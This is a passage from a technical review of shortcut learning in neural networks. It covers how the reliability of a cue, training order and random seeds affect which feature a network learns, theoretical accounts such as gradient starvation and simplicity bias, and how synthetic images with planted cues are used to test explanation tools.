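These results seem to conflict with those of Park and colleagues, whose fully trained networks mostly followed the texture even with 25 per cent counterexamples. The results probably differ because ResNet-18 could learn the intended feature better than Park and colleagues' networks could. Without any shortcut, ResNet-18 identified the digits' shapes at least 99 per cent of the time, so a rule based on shape fitted both the counterexamples and the other images. Park and colleagues' networks recognised only 30.5 per cent of the photographed objects when the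 texture carried no information, so a texture that was right 75 per cent of the time was a better guide. Neither study tested this explanation directly, but the exception in Eulig and colleagues' results supports it. Texture was the one factor that ResNet-18 struggled to identify without a shortcut, at 62 per cent accuracy.

The combinations in the counterexamples also matter. In another experiment, Eulig and colleagues added new combinations of size and hue to the training images and tested ResNet-18 on the combinations that were still missing. Accuracy was 1 per cent with a perfect correlation, and 19, 42 and 53 per cent after they added one, two and three combinations. In their uneven design, where blue always meant 2, the varied colours of the other digits hardly helped the network recognise a red or green 2, and accuracy was on average only 2 points higher than with a perfect correlation.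 A designer therefore cannot assume that counterexamples for one label will help the network with the others.

### The order of training

Park and colleagues also tested whether a network is less likely to adopt a cue that was unreliable early in training. They drew four shapes in four textures, with shape as the label, and trained a small convolutional network in several ways. After normal training on images with a strong texture cue, the network scored 89.4 per cent on matched images but 5.6 per cent on conflict images. A network that began with random textures scored 87.7 per cent on matched images and 81.2 per cent on conflict images.

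A small vision transformer showed a similar pattern. Normal training gave 3.8 per cent on conflict images, while starting training on a mixture of images that emphasised structure, such as silhouettes and edges, gave 64.3 per cent.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of order. A network that starts with random textures also sees many more counterexamples in total, which could explain the improvement by itself. A cleaner test would use the same two training sets in both orders.

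Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, made this comparison with agents, programs that choose actions and learn from rewards. Each agent saw an image of a maze containing one object and earned a reward for reaching it. The object had the same colour and shape in every maze, so the two features were perfectly confounded. Some agents then trained on a second object. Afterwards, Brown and Young placed two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first.

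Reversing the order of the two training objects often changed the agents' choices if the objects shared a colour or shape. For example, an agent that trained on a red diamond and then a red cross was drawn much less to crosses than an agent that trained only on the red cross. It had learned to approach red objects in the first stage, and doing so also earned the reward in the second, so it had less reason to learn the cross. When the two objects had nothing in common, Brown and Young found no strong effect of order.

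Early training without a shortcut does not keep a network from learning one later. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Park and colleagues further trained the fully trained networks that had started with a match probability of 0.10, this time on images with a strong texture cue. After one epoch, accuracy on conflict images fell from 30.5 to 4.7 per cent, and the share of answers that followed the texture rose from 6.8 to 82.7 per cent. After 48 epochs, every network followed the texture every time, whatever its earlier training.

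The benefit lasted better with textured digits. A small convolutional network that had started with a match probability of 0.25 still scored 63.3 per cent on conflict images after one epoch with a strong cue, and a small attention-based network scored 95.4 per cent. One possible reason is that a network that already recognises the digits has a low loss, so further training changes its weights less. The networks trained on photographs recognised few objects, so they could quickly lower their high loss by using the texture. In either case, it is safest to keep counterexamples in the data throughout training, as Park and colleagues recommend.

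### Variation between training runs

A network's choice of cue can also depend on chance. The best evidence comes from a maze experiment that began with *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Agents that had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They generally went to the gem, which suggested that they had learned the colour instead of the shape.

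Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the program shrank each picture before the agent received it, which erased the line in about half of the mazes but the gem in only about a fifth. They built a simpler version in which both objects were always visible and trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed. Most still chose the yellow gem over the red line, but many of the same agents chose the line when it was green.

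This is partly because of how computers store colours. A yellow pixel has high values in the red and green channels and zero in the blue, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through the green channel alone. On a black background, a red line is invisible in that channel, so the agent goes to the yellow gem. A green line looks exactly like the training line in that channel. An apparent general preference for colour or shape could therefore depend on which channel an agent happened to use.

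This account is incomplete. Among agents trained on black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a green and a red line explained only 56 per cent of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line, which is visible in only one channel. When these agents chose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half went to each, and the researchers could not explain why.

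To look for rarer behaviour, the researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem, which matched the goal's colour, to a yellow line, which matched its shape. They tested every agent in 1,000 mazes for each choice, so luck in the test mazes cannot explain this result. But they searched many measurements for unusual agents, so they were likely to find some kind of outlier.

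One case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000. If the rate is 1 in 512, a study with ten training runs has a 2 per cent chance of including such a case, and would need about 1,500 runs for a 95 per cent chance. The ten runs by Scimeca and colleagues agreed closely, which shows what usually happens but cannot rule out rare exceptions.

Networks trained on the same task may differ more when the feature they learn is harder. Hermann and Lampinen compared the internal activations of such networks, using a correlation in which 1 means that two networks represent the same images as similar. The correlation averaged 0.62 for networks trained to recognise shape and 0.41 for networks trained to recognise texture, which was harder. These figures compare activations, so they do not show that the networks' answers varied as much.

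### What depends on the drawing

Fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers all relied heavily on one cue when several predicted the labels perfectly, and most of the networks that Park and colleagues tested relied more on texture as it became more reliable. These general patterns are more dependable than rankings of particular factors, which also reflect how a program draws each factor.

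Texture was weaker than shape in Trifeature and never served as a shortcut for Eulig and colleagues, but it overwhelmed shape in Park and colleagues' drawings. Eulig and colleagues used small pieces of greyscale texture that were hard for ResNet-18 to distinguish even without competing cues. Park and colleagues used a distinct pattern for each label. Greyscale versions of these patterns had much the same effect in a test with four labels, so colour did not account for their strength. Conflict accuracy was 81.4 per cent at a match probability of 0.25 and 2.6 per cent with a perfect cue.

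In the well-known conflict images from 2018, the strength of texture also depends on the rendering. Burgert and colleagues point out that the texture in these images also carries the original object's colours, so an answer that matches it may not be due to texture alone. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) notes that the measured preference also changes with the training data and with augmentation (randomly altering training images).

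The strength of a cue can vary even between two values of the same factor. Brown and Young found that shape generally influenced their agents more than colour, the reverse of the usual result in the drawn images. An agent trained on a red cross mainly sought crosses, but one trained on a red diamond mainly sought red objects, so a researcher who tested only diamonds would have concluded that colour beats shape. They estimated the strength of each feature by fitting a model to the choices of 298 agents, which gave 8.9 for a cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for a diamond. Black scored only 1.6, probably because the maze walls were also black.

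Park and colleagues tested one aspect of the drawing by varying the strength of the texture laid over the photographs. With fixed weights and a perfect cue, accuracy on conflict images was 28.2 per cent for the faintest texture and 7.8 per cent for the strongest. At a match probability of 0.10, accuracy was 70.4 per cent for the faintest and 52.0 per cent for the strongest. A more reliable cue lowered accuracy at every strength they tried, but the size of the effect depended on how visible the texture was.

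## Mathematical accounts of why the easier cue is learned first

In most mathematical accounts of shortcut learning, a network that has learned one cue learns others more slowly. Training changes each weight in proportion to the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Once the network has made the loss small by using one cue, the gradients are small too, and the weights change little. The accounts differ on why the easier cue comes first and on whether the network ever learns the harder one.

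### How a learned cue reduces the gradient

Let the label *y* be +1 or −1 and let *f*(*x*) be the network's output. The margin *m* = *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive when the answer is correct and grows with the network's confidence. For two labels, cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss,

ℓ(*m*) = log(1 + e^(−*m*)),

and an image pushes on the weights with a strength of

*g*(*m*) = 1/(1 + e^*m*).

Before the network has learned anything, the margin is about 0 and *g* is 0.5. If a cue alone raises the margin to 5, *g* falls to 0.0067. Weights that could detect the intended feature then receive a signal about 75 times weaker, although that feature is as informative as before.

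A counterexample has the opposite effect. If the cue points to the wrong label, the margin is −5 and *g* is 0.993, so one counterexample influences training as much as 148 matching images. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that this can overcome capable networks' preference for the simpler cue.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proved a version of this for very wide networks. It assigns each feature a strength and shows that, when the learning of two features is linked, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

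The same paper illustrates this with points in a plane and a network of 500 hidden units. When a straight line could separate the two classes by a small gap, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. When the points were shifted slightly to close the gap, it used both coordinates. Longer training and several standard changes to the training method did not make the first network use the vertical coordinate, but a penalty on large outputs did, because it kept the margins small.

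For the stars and moons, this argument predicts that a network that learns position first will learn little about shape, but it doesn't explain why the network learns position first. To test the argument, a researcher could add the output penalty and train on the same images. If the margins stayed small and the network still ignored shape, a lack of gradient could not be the reason.

A network may also learn the weaker feature faintly instead of not at all. In a well-known set of images, a handwritten 0 always appears with a photograph of a car and a 1 with a truck. In earlier experiments, networks' answers depended entirely on the digit. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examined the leading components of such networks and found that the networks generally did pick up the photographs.

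### An exclusive-or label with a simpler cue

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) follow a network throughout training. Each example has *d* inputs, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or of the first two, *y* = −*x*₁*x*₂, so it is +1 when they differ. The third input, *x*₃, equals the label with probability *p*. The remaining inputs are random.

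Only *x*₃ predicts the label by itself. The network has one layer of ReLU units, and its output is the average of their values, each multiplied by an output weight *a*. All weights start small, and training draws a new batch of examples at every step.

Training begins with a very short phase in which the sign of each unit's weight on *x*₃ comes to match the sign of its *a*. A unit with a positive *a* raises the output, so it helps if the unit responds to *x*₃ = +1, which requires a positive weight on *x*₃. About half the units start with the wrong sign, and training corrects them in this phase.

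The cue then grows exponentially. While the outputs are near zero, the push on a unit's cue weight is about *a*(*p* − ½), however small that weight is. The push towards the exclusive-or depends on how often *x*₁ and *x*₂ determine whether the unit switches on. At first the many random inputs usually determine this, and the probability that *x*₁ and *x*₂ do is only of order 1/√*d*, or roughly one in ten for 100 inputs. Both features grow by a similar percentage per step, but the cue has a large head start.

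In the last and longest phase, the cue suppresses the exclusive-or. Matching examples now have a margin of about +*m* and counterexamples a margin of about −*m*. The cue weights grow at a rate proportional to

*p* − 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)),

which slows as *m* increases. LaBonte and Muthukumar's upper limit on the growth of the exclusive-or weights contains the factor e^(−*m*), so a stronger cue leaves less room for them to grow.

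The theorem covers about as many training steps as a network would need to learn the exclusive-or if *x*₃ were absent. With probability close to 1, accuracy after those steps is at least 1 − *d*^(−*C*) on matching examples and at most *d*^(−*C*) on counterexamples, where *C* is a positive constant. As the number of inputs, *d*, grows, accuracy tends to 1 on matching examples and to 0 on counterexamples.

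This result depends on the strong assumption that the share of counterexamples, 1 − *p*, is much smaller than 1/log *d*, so it must shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. The proof requires the cue to keep growing until *m* is about log log *d*. But growth stops at *m* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where the counterexamples balance the matching examples. If the share of counterexamples were fixed, growth would stop too soon once *d* was large enough.

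The value of 1/log *d* falls slowly, from 0.22 for 100 inputs to 0.09 for the 40,000 pixels of a star or moon image. Since "much smaller" has no exact value, nobody can use the theorem to decide whether 5 per cent of counterexamples is few enough for a particular dataset.

The evidence for a fixed share of counterexamples is preliminary. LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated a network with 100 inputs and 10 units. When counterexamples were common enough, the cue weights first rose and then fell. Several units began to learn the exclusive-or around step 500, while others kept the cue. In a simplified calculation for a single unit, the exclusive-or also eventually overtakes the cue for any fixed share below one half.

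For a fully connected network trained on the stars and moons, position corresponds to *x*₃ and shape to the exclusive-or, because one weighted sum of pixels can express the corner rule but not the shape rule. The account therefore predicts that the network learns position first and scores close to zero on a conflict test.

A theorem holds in its own setting, but an experiment could show that it does not extend to pictures. One test would replace the pixels with three main inputs, two for the shape's coordinates and one for its identity. The corner rule would then be the exclusive-or, and shape would be the simple cue. If the account is right, the network should now learn shape first. If it still learned the corner rule first, the account would be wrong about what makes position easy.

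### How the delay depends on the correlation

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) varied the difficulty of both features. Many of their features are parities, which are products of several inputs that are each +1 or −1. The exclusive-or is essentially a parity of two inputs. With *n* inputs in total, each additional input in the product reduces the gradient at the start of training by a factor of roughly √*n*, so a cue that multiplies fewer inputs is usually learned first.

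They trained a two-layer network of 100 units on a constant supply of new examples. In one experiment, the cue was a parity of four inputs, the intended feature was a parity of ten, and the match probability was 0.9. The network relied on the cue first and learned the intended feature later, mostly in separate units. Simpler cues and stronger correlations lengthened the delay, but the network eventually learned the intended feature perfectly even at a match probability of 0.99.

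A short calculation explains the delay. Suppose one part of the network has learned the cue and the rest has learned nothing. The loss is lowest when the cue contributes a margin of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the same value at which the cue stops growing in LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis. Each matching example then pushes with strength 1 − *p* and each counterexample with strength *p*. Multiplied by their shares of the data, the two groups contribute *p*(1 − *p*) each. Their total is 2*p*(1 − *p*), compared with ½ when there is no cue, so the gradient for the intended feature falls to

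4*p*(1 − *p*)

of its original size.

| Match probability | Margin from the cue | Gradient left for the intended feature | Steps until the intended feature overtakes the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.2 | 36% | about 370 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 4.0% | about 1,700 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.4% | about 11,000 |
| 1.00 | no limit | falls towards 0 | never |

The first three step counts are rough estimates from LaBonte and Muthukumar's single-unit formula, with a learning rate of 0.05 and a starting weight of 0.001 on the intended feature. The formula also predicts slow learning when *p* is close to ½ and the cue is nearly useless, because it makes the unit's output weight depend on the cue's strength.

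Networks sometimes learn the easier cue and the intended feature during the same phase of training. Qiu and colleagues also used staircase features, which are sums of nested products such as *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃. A network can learn these one term at a time, and it learned parts of the cue and of the intended feature simultaneously.

If shape behaves like a harder parity, a fully connected network should learn position first and shape later, provided the images include counterexamples. At a match probability of 0.95, the gradient for shape should be about a fifth of its usual size. The analysis requires an unlimited supply of new images, which a generator can provide. The account would be wrong if a stronger correlation did not lengthen the delay in learning shape, or if the network never learned shape even though it could do so from images without the position cue.

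The size of the training batches may also matter. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* assumes that a network already contains separate parts for the cue and the intended feature. Under that assumption, training on the full dataset at every step mainly strengthens the part for the cue, while training on small random batches mainly strengthens the part for the intended feature. In an experiment with coloured digits, smaller batches reduced reliance on colour.

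LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem does not cover the small batches that helped with the coloured digits, so the two results need not conflict. The theorem also uses random batches, but it requires them to be so large that chance differences between them nearly average out.

### The neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel measures how a training step on one image changes the network's output for another. For images *x* and *x*′ it is

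*k*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ (∂*f*(*x*)/∂*w*) · (∂*f*(*x*′)/∂*w*),

where the sum runs over all weights *w*. The kernel is large when the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same way. In a very wide network it hardly changes during training, which makes learning much easier to analyse.

The labels can then be divided into patterns, called eigenfunctions, that the network learns independently. With a squared-error loss, the remaining error in each pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλ*t*), where *t* is time, η is the learning rate and λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. If one eigenvalue is ten times another, the slower pattern still has 63 per cent of its initial error when the faster one has 1 per cent left. In this account, the easier cue is the one that lies mostly in patterns with large eigenvalues.

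Hermann and colleagues analyse two kernels, one for linear networks and one for ReLU networks. Both depend only on the lengths of the two inputs and their dot product. For images with pixels of 0 or 1, the dot product is the number of lit pixels that the images share.

This makes it possible to compare position with shape. Suppose again that a star has 1,600 lit pixels and a moon has 1,200, but that both now appear equally often in every quarter of the canvas. Two images whose shapes are in different quarters share no lit pixels. If the shapes are in the same quarter, which has 10,000 pixels, and we ignore its borders, two stars share an average of 1,600²/10,000 = 256 lit pixels, a star and a moon share 192, and two moons share 144.

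One measure of how well a rule fits the kernel is the average number of pixels two images share, counted as positive if the rule gives both images the same label and negative if it does not. For pairs in the same quarter, the position rule scores 196 and the shape rule 4, so position fits 49 times as well. The shape rule's score comes from the difference in area between the shapes. The ReLU kernel also contains some information about outlines, but mainly from pairs of shapes in almost the same place.

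The kernel also explains the errors on unfamiliar positions. A star in the top left quarter shares pixels only with training moons, which pull its output towards "moon". This explanation does not apply to a convolutional network with global pooling, which can match a patch in one place to the same patch elsewhere. It would fail for a fully connected network if the kernel fitted position better on balanced images but the network still learned shape first. That could happen in a narrow network, where the kernel changes a lot during training.

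*Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) describes a related finding, that networks learn differences between the average images of each class before they learn more complex statistics. The average star image is bright in two quarters and the average moon image in the other two, so the averages show position, but averaging blurs away the shapes' outlines. The finding therefore also predicts that networks learn position before shape. A network that learned shape first on such images would be evidence against this account.

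### Two results about linear networks

Hermann and colleagues used the kernel to prove that ReLU networks are biased towards a more available feature and that linear networks, whose units compute only weighted sums, are not. The proof applies to wide two-layer networks trained on the study's Gaussian data, and it assumes that examples with the same label vary very little. In these data, α is a feature's amplification and μ increases with its predictivity.

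The proof measures bias differently from the experiments, by rescaling one feature slightly and calculating how much the network's prediction function changes. A network is biased towards availability if rescaling the more available feature has the larger effect.

Rescaling a feature has no effect on a linear network by this measure. The network's kernel has only one pattern with a non-zero eigenvalue, so rescaling multiplies the whole prediction function by a constant, which the comparison removes. The approximate ReLU kernel that Hermann and colleagues use has two such patterns, and rescaling changes how they mix. The ReLU network is then more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product αμ. If the predictivity is 0.85 for the cue and 0.9 for the intended feature, the cue should have the larger effect once its amplification is more than about 1.24 times that of the intended feature.

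The two features' effects first differ at the ninth derivative. The theorem therefore establishes the direction of the bias in this idealised case but shows little about its size. A change in position alters many pixel values at once, so the account predicts that a ReLU network will favour position over shape when both are equally reliable. The account would be wrong if making a feature change the input more, without changing its reliability, did not increase the network's reliance on it.

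*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* reaches an apparently opposite conclusion, finding shortcut learning in linear networks. Its data form clusters, with large ones for examples where the cue matches the label and small ones for counterexamples. Larger clusters produce larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster. They also keep more influence after training. If the cluster centres are at right angles and have length 1, the size of a cluster's contribution to the trained network is

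π/(σ² + π),

where π is the cluster's share of the data and σ² is the variance within clusters.

If a matching cluster holds 47.5 per cent of the data and a cluster of counterexamples holds 2.5 per cent, their contributions depend on the variance, σ². When σ² is 0.5, the contributions are 0.49 and 0.048, a tenfold difference. When σ² is 0.001, they are 0.998 and 0.96. The effect almost disappears when the variance is very small, as Hermann and colleagues assume it is.

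The two results are compatible because they use different definitions of bias. Hermann and colleagues vary how far a feature moves the input, while *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* varies how many examples contain the cue. The second paper also analyses the linear function with the lowest squared error. In their experiments, Hermann and colleagues measure excess reliance by subtracting the best classifier's reliance on a feature from the model's. The linear function would have no excess reliance by this measure if the best classifier were also linear, but it can still fail on counterexamples.

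The linear network in the proof by Hermann and colleagues is "unbiased" only in the narrow sense that the proof's measure of bias is zero. Its prediction function still depends heavily on the more available feature. Written in terms of the two features, the function gives them weights proportional to α²μ, so if both are equally predictive and the cue is amplified twice as much as the other feature, the cue has four times the weight.

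With ordinary variation among examples, a linear network trained to the lowest squared error can cancel the amplification. This is consistent with the experiments, in which linear networks showed relatively little bias.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* also argues that the output penalty does not fully remedy gradient starvation. As the penalty becomes stronger, a linear network trained with cross-entropy approaches the squared-error solution. Larger clusters still have more influence on that solution, so large margins cannot be the only cause of shortcuts.

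For position and shape, this account predicts that adding images that break the correlation will reduce reliance on position, but that rare images will have less influence than common ones. A generator could narrow the range of positions where each shape appears, which reduces the variance within clusters. If the account extends to such images, the frequency of counterexamples should then affect the trained network less. If frequency had just as much effect, that would be evidence against the account.

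### Simple rules and the space of possible weights

Scimeca and colleagues explain the order of cues by the complexity of the rules. The Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*f*) of a rule *f* is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Earlier theoretical work found that a network with random weights computes *f* with a probability of at most about

2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*),

where *a* and *b* are constants. If *a* is 1, ten extra bits of complexity lower this limit about a thousandfold. Complex rules must therefore be rare among all possible settings of the weights, and training is more likely to reach a simple one.

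As evidence, they traced a path through the space of weights from a network that used colour to one that used orientation. Every network on the path fitted the training images, and the networks along most of it used colour. This suggests that colour solutions take up more of the space, although a single path is not enough to measure their volume.

Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed exactly, so Scimeca and colleagues instead used the network size they had measured for each cue. This works within one family of networks but can mislead across families. For example, a template for the corners needs 40,000 weights in a fully connected network, but a very short program can describe it.

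Scimeca and colleagues did not test position as a cue, but their account predicts that a fully connected network will use it, because recognising a shape anywhere in the image requires separate detectors for many places. A small convolutional network with global pooling should use shape, because a few filters can detect it anywhere. Both predictions fit the star and moon results. The account would be wrong if networks regularly used the cue with the more complex rule when both cues were equally reliable. The conflicting measurements for shape and size are already some evidence against it.

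Whether volume or the training method matters more may depend on the amount of data. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied small networks with two-valued weights. They estimated how many weight settings fit 30, 300 or 600 training images, and how accurate the resulting networks were on new images. Ordinary training generally found more accurate networks than random sampling would, but this advantage shrank as the training set grew, so the volume account is weakest for small datasets. Pakman and colleagues measured ordinary test accuracy, so their results do not show which cues the networks used.

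Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give the complexity account a more precise form. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. With *N* training images, the total length is

*L* + *N* · *h*,

where *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and *h* is the average number of bits needed to correct its predictions for one image. A simple cue has a small *L*, but if it is sometimes wrong, its corrections become more expensive as *N* grows.

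Suppose the shape rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the position rule but is always right. If the position rule is right 95 per cent of the time, correcting its errors takes 0.29 bits per image, so the shape rule gives a shorter total description after about 7,000 images. If the position rule is right 99 per cent of the time, this takes about 25,000 images. If the position rule is always right, its description stays shorter however many images there are.

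Marty and colleagues tested their theory on handwritten digits with a colour cue and a watermark. They estimated *L* from how quickly a network learned each feature when the others carried no information, so that competition between features would not affect the estimate. Across their experiments, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976. In practice the switch was gradual, and networks near the switching point used both features.

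The watermarks were highly reliable in training but hard to learn, because the network had to memorise many patterns. With enough images, networks switched from using the digits to using the watermarks, which would be unreliable in a new setting, so more data did not always help.

This account predicts that a fully connected network trained on the original star and moon images will keep using position no matter how many images it is trained on. The prediction would be wrong if a network switched to shape after training on more images with the same perfect correlation. If the training images included counterexamples, the researcher could first estimate the switching point and then check whether training sets on either side of it lead to different rules.

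## Using images with known cues to check explanation tools

An explanation tool shows which parts or properties of an image influenced a trained model's answer. Saliency maps, the most common kind, score every pixel's importance and display the scores as a heat map. Concept methods score properties that people can name, such as "striped". When a model is trained on photographs, nobody knows the correct explanation, so a plausible but wrong one is hard to recognise. With generated images, researchers can add a cue, train a model that uses it, and check whether the tool identifies it.

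### Confirming that the model uses the cue

A cue can predict the label without influencing the model, so a fair test of an explanation tool must first measure the cue's influence. After training the model, researchers change the cue in test images and measure how much the model's predictions change. They then compare the tool's output with this measured effect.

A good explanation tool can look bad if nobody checks which cues the network uses. Suppose colour and shape both predict the label perfectly, and a network uses only colour. A tool that gives shape no importance is right about the network, but a benchmark that takes shape as the correct answer would mark it wrong. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) therefore distinguishes ground truth about which features determine the label in the data from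 ground truth about which features influence the model.

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) reassigns the labels so that the original contents of the image predict them less well. A model must then use the planted cue to score highly.

Some benchmarks assume that the model uses the planted cue. Holzapfel and colleagues state this assumption explicitly for their artificial signals. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) makes the same assumption about circles, squares and triangles drawn over crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The assumption is fairly safe there, because the backgrounds do not predict the shape. But a network could recognise a triangle by one corner, and the benchmark would still require the map to cover the whole triangle.

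A model may also follow a cue on only some images. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) therefore tests shortcut detection only on inputs where the model followed the planted cue despite contrary evidence.

### A concept tool tested on 400 fine-tuned models

Janizek and colleagues measured the effect of every planted feature when they tested their own tool, Visual Concept Ranking. The tool is for large multimodal models, which take text and images as input and produce text. It first uses OpenCLIP, a separate model that matches pictures with captions, to score how well each word in a long list fits each image. A linear regression then finds the direction in the multimodal model's activations that best predicts the scores for a word. Finally, the tool calculates how much the model's answer changes along that direction:

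ψ = (1/*N*) Σ ∇*S*(**a**ᵢ) · **v**,

where **a**ᵢ holds the activations for image *i*, *S* is the log-probability of the answer, **v** is the word's direction (with length one) and *N* is the number of images. A positive ψ means that more of the concept should make the answer more likely.

Janizek and colleagues ran the test on their eight pairs of drawn features: red and green, left and right, top and bottom, one and many, horizontal and vertical, square and circle, empty and filled, and striped and solid. For each pair, they set the correlation between one feature and the label to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and gave the other feature the opposite correlation. They fine-tuned the model OpenFlamingo-4B to answer "positive" or "negative" ten times per setting, each time on a resampled set of 400 images. This produced 400 fine-tuned models with two features each, or 800 comparisons.

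A feature's measured effect was the model's average probability for "positive" on the balanced test images with the feature, minus the average on those without it. Because this is calculated from the model's outputs, a mistake in the training counts would not invalidate the comparison.

The tool's scores and the measured effects had a correlation of 0.53, so the scores accounted for about 28 per cent of the variation in the effects. Within six of the pairs, the correlation was above 0.6. There was no significant positive correlation for left and right, or for top and bottom.

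For two of the six successes, Janizek and colleagues chose the words after seeing the results. The words they had planned to use for empty and filled shapes, and for striped and solid ones, did not rank as important, so they used the words that the tool ranked highest instead. These were "loops" and "spots" for the first pair, and "bars" and "cube" for the second. A user would also read the top of the list, but choosing words this way makes the correlations for these pairs look better than a fixed choice would.

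A simpler method did slightly better in this test. It correlates OpenCLIP's score for a word with the model's outputs, without using the model's internals. To find out when using the internals helps, Janizek and colleagues left out the position pairs and fine-tuned 60 models on data where the correlations changed between training and testing.

| | Reliable feature | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
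| Correlation with the label in training | +1.0 | −0.8 |
| Correlation with the label in the test images | +1.0 | about +0.6 |
| Expected effect on "positive" | raises it | lowers it |
| Right direction, Visual Concept Ranking | 98% | 92% |
| Right direction, inputs and outputs only | 100% | 18% |

The simpler method fails because the two features now occur together. The model outputs "positive" when the reliable feature is present, and the spurious one is usually in the same image, so the spurious feature correlates with "positive" outputs even if it makes that output less likely. An auditor who collects images from a new hospital could make the same mistake.

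However, the 92 per cent figure assumes that the models learned to use the spurious feature. Janizek and colleagues counted a negative score for that feature as correct because of its correlation with the labels in training. The reliable feature already predicted every training label, so a model could have ignored the spurious one, and a clearly negative score would then be wrong. Comparing each score with the feature's measured effect on balanced images would avoid this assumption.

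### Why position is hard for this tool and easier for a map

Janizek and colleagues do not say why their tool fails on position. The most likely cause is the labelling step. OpenCLIP may give the word "left" nearly the same score whether an ellipse is on the left or the right, so the regression fits noise and finds a meaningless direction. Because the generator records the position of each ellipse, researchers could test this explanation by replacing OpenCLIP's scores with the recorded positions and running the tool again. If it still failed, the fault would lie in how the tool reads the model's activations.

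A saliency map has a value for every pixel, so it can show where a cue is without naming the location. Janizek and colleagues therefore regard position as a strength of such maps. This is true when the cue sits in a fixed place, like a marker in the corner of an X-ray, but when the cue is the position of the object itself, how well a map shows it depends heavily on the kind of map.

For example, the corner template for the stars and moons has weights of +1 in the star quarters and −1 in the moon quarters. The simplest saliency map is the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each pixel. For this template, the slope equals the pixel's weight, so the map shows the corner rule exactly and is the same for every image.

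Many studies take absolute values before they display a map, which gives every pixel the value 1 and hides the rule. Other methods multiply the gradient by the pixel value. This leaves only the lit pixels, so the map shows a star, and a researcher would probably conclude that the network recognises shapes. The researcher could find the mistake by moving the star to a moon quarter, where its pixels would change from +1 to −1.

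### Maps that highlight whatever stands out

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, tested whether attribution maps change when the importance of an object changes. They pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, onto ten kinds of scene, with 1,000 images for each combination. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene.

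Removing the objects reduced the object network's accuracy from 91.1 to 9.7 per cent, which is about chance. The scene network's accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0 to 95.5 per cent. A good explanation should therefore give the object much more importance in the object network than in the scene network.

TCAV and Grad-CAM showed the largest contrast. TCAV is a concept method that resembles Visual Concept Ranking but learns each concept from example images the user supplies. Grad-CAM makes a coarse heat map by weighting the channels of the last convolutional layer by their effect on the output.

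Yang and Kim also varied the importance of a single cue by pasting a dog into every image of one or more scene classes. When only bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97 to 78 per cent. When all ten classes had dogs, accuracy fell only from 95 to 93 per cent. TCAV and Grad-CAM scores followed this change closely. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, showed the edges of the dog however many classes had dogs.

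Another test used images with an added dog whose pixels had been adjusted until it hardly affected the network's output. Most methods, except Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, still gave the dog's region much more importance than before the dog was added in over 80 per cent of the images. The plain gradient had been poor at telling the object network from the scene network, so the ranking of methods depends on the test.

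Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found a similar problem in five popular methods, which did not include Grad-CAM or TCAV. They laid a translucent watermark over photographs of cats and dogs. In one training set, the watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats. In a balanced set, it appeared on half of each, and in a third set it appeared on none.

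Performance was measured by AUROC, which here is the probability that a network ranks a random dog image above a random cat image. Networks trained on the confounded set scored 0.92 on test images with the same confound and 0.79 on balanced images, so they used the watermark. Networks trained on the balanced set scored 0.89 on both.

The maps barely reflected this difference. On watermarked images, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance, regardless of training. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. Whether the training set was confounded or balanced explained at most 3 per cent of the variation. An edge filter, which uses no network, produced similar maps.

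Some of this importance could be legitimate, because a network trained on the balanced set may have to subtract the watermark to detect the animal underneath. But watermarks received the most importance in the networks trained without them, even though those networks' AUROC fell only from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images had a watermark.

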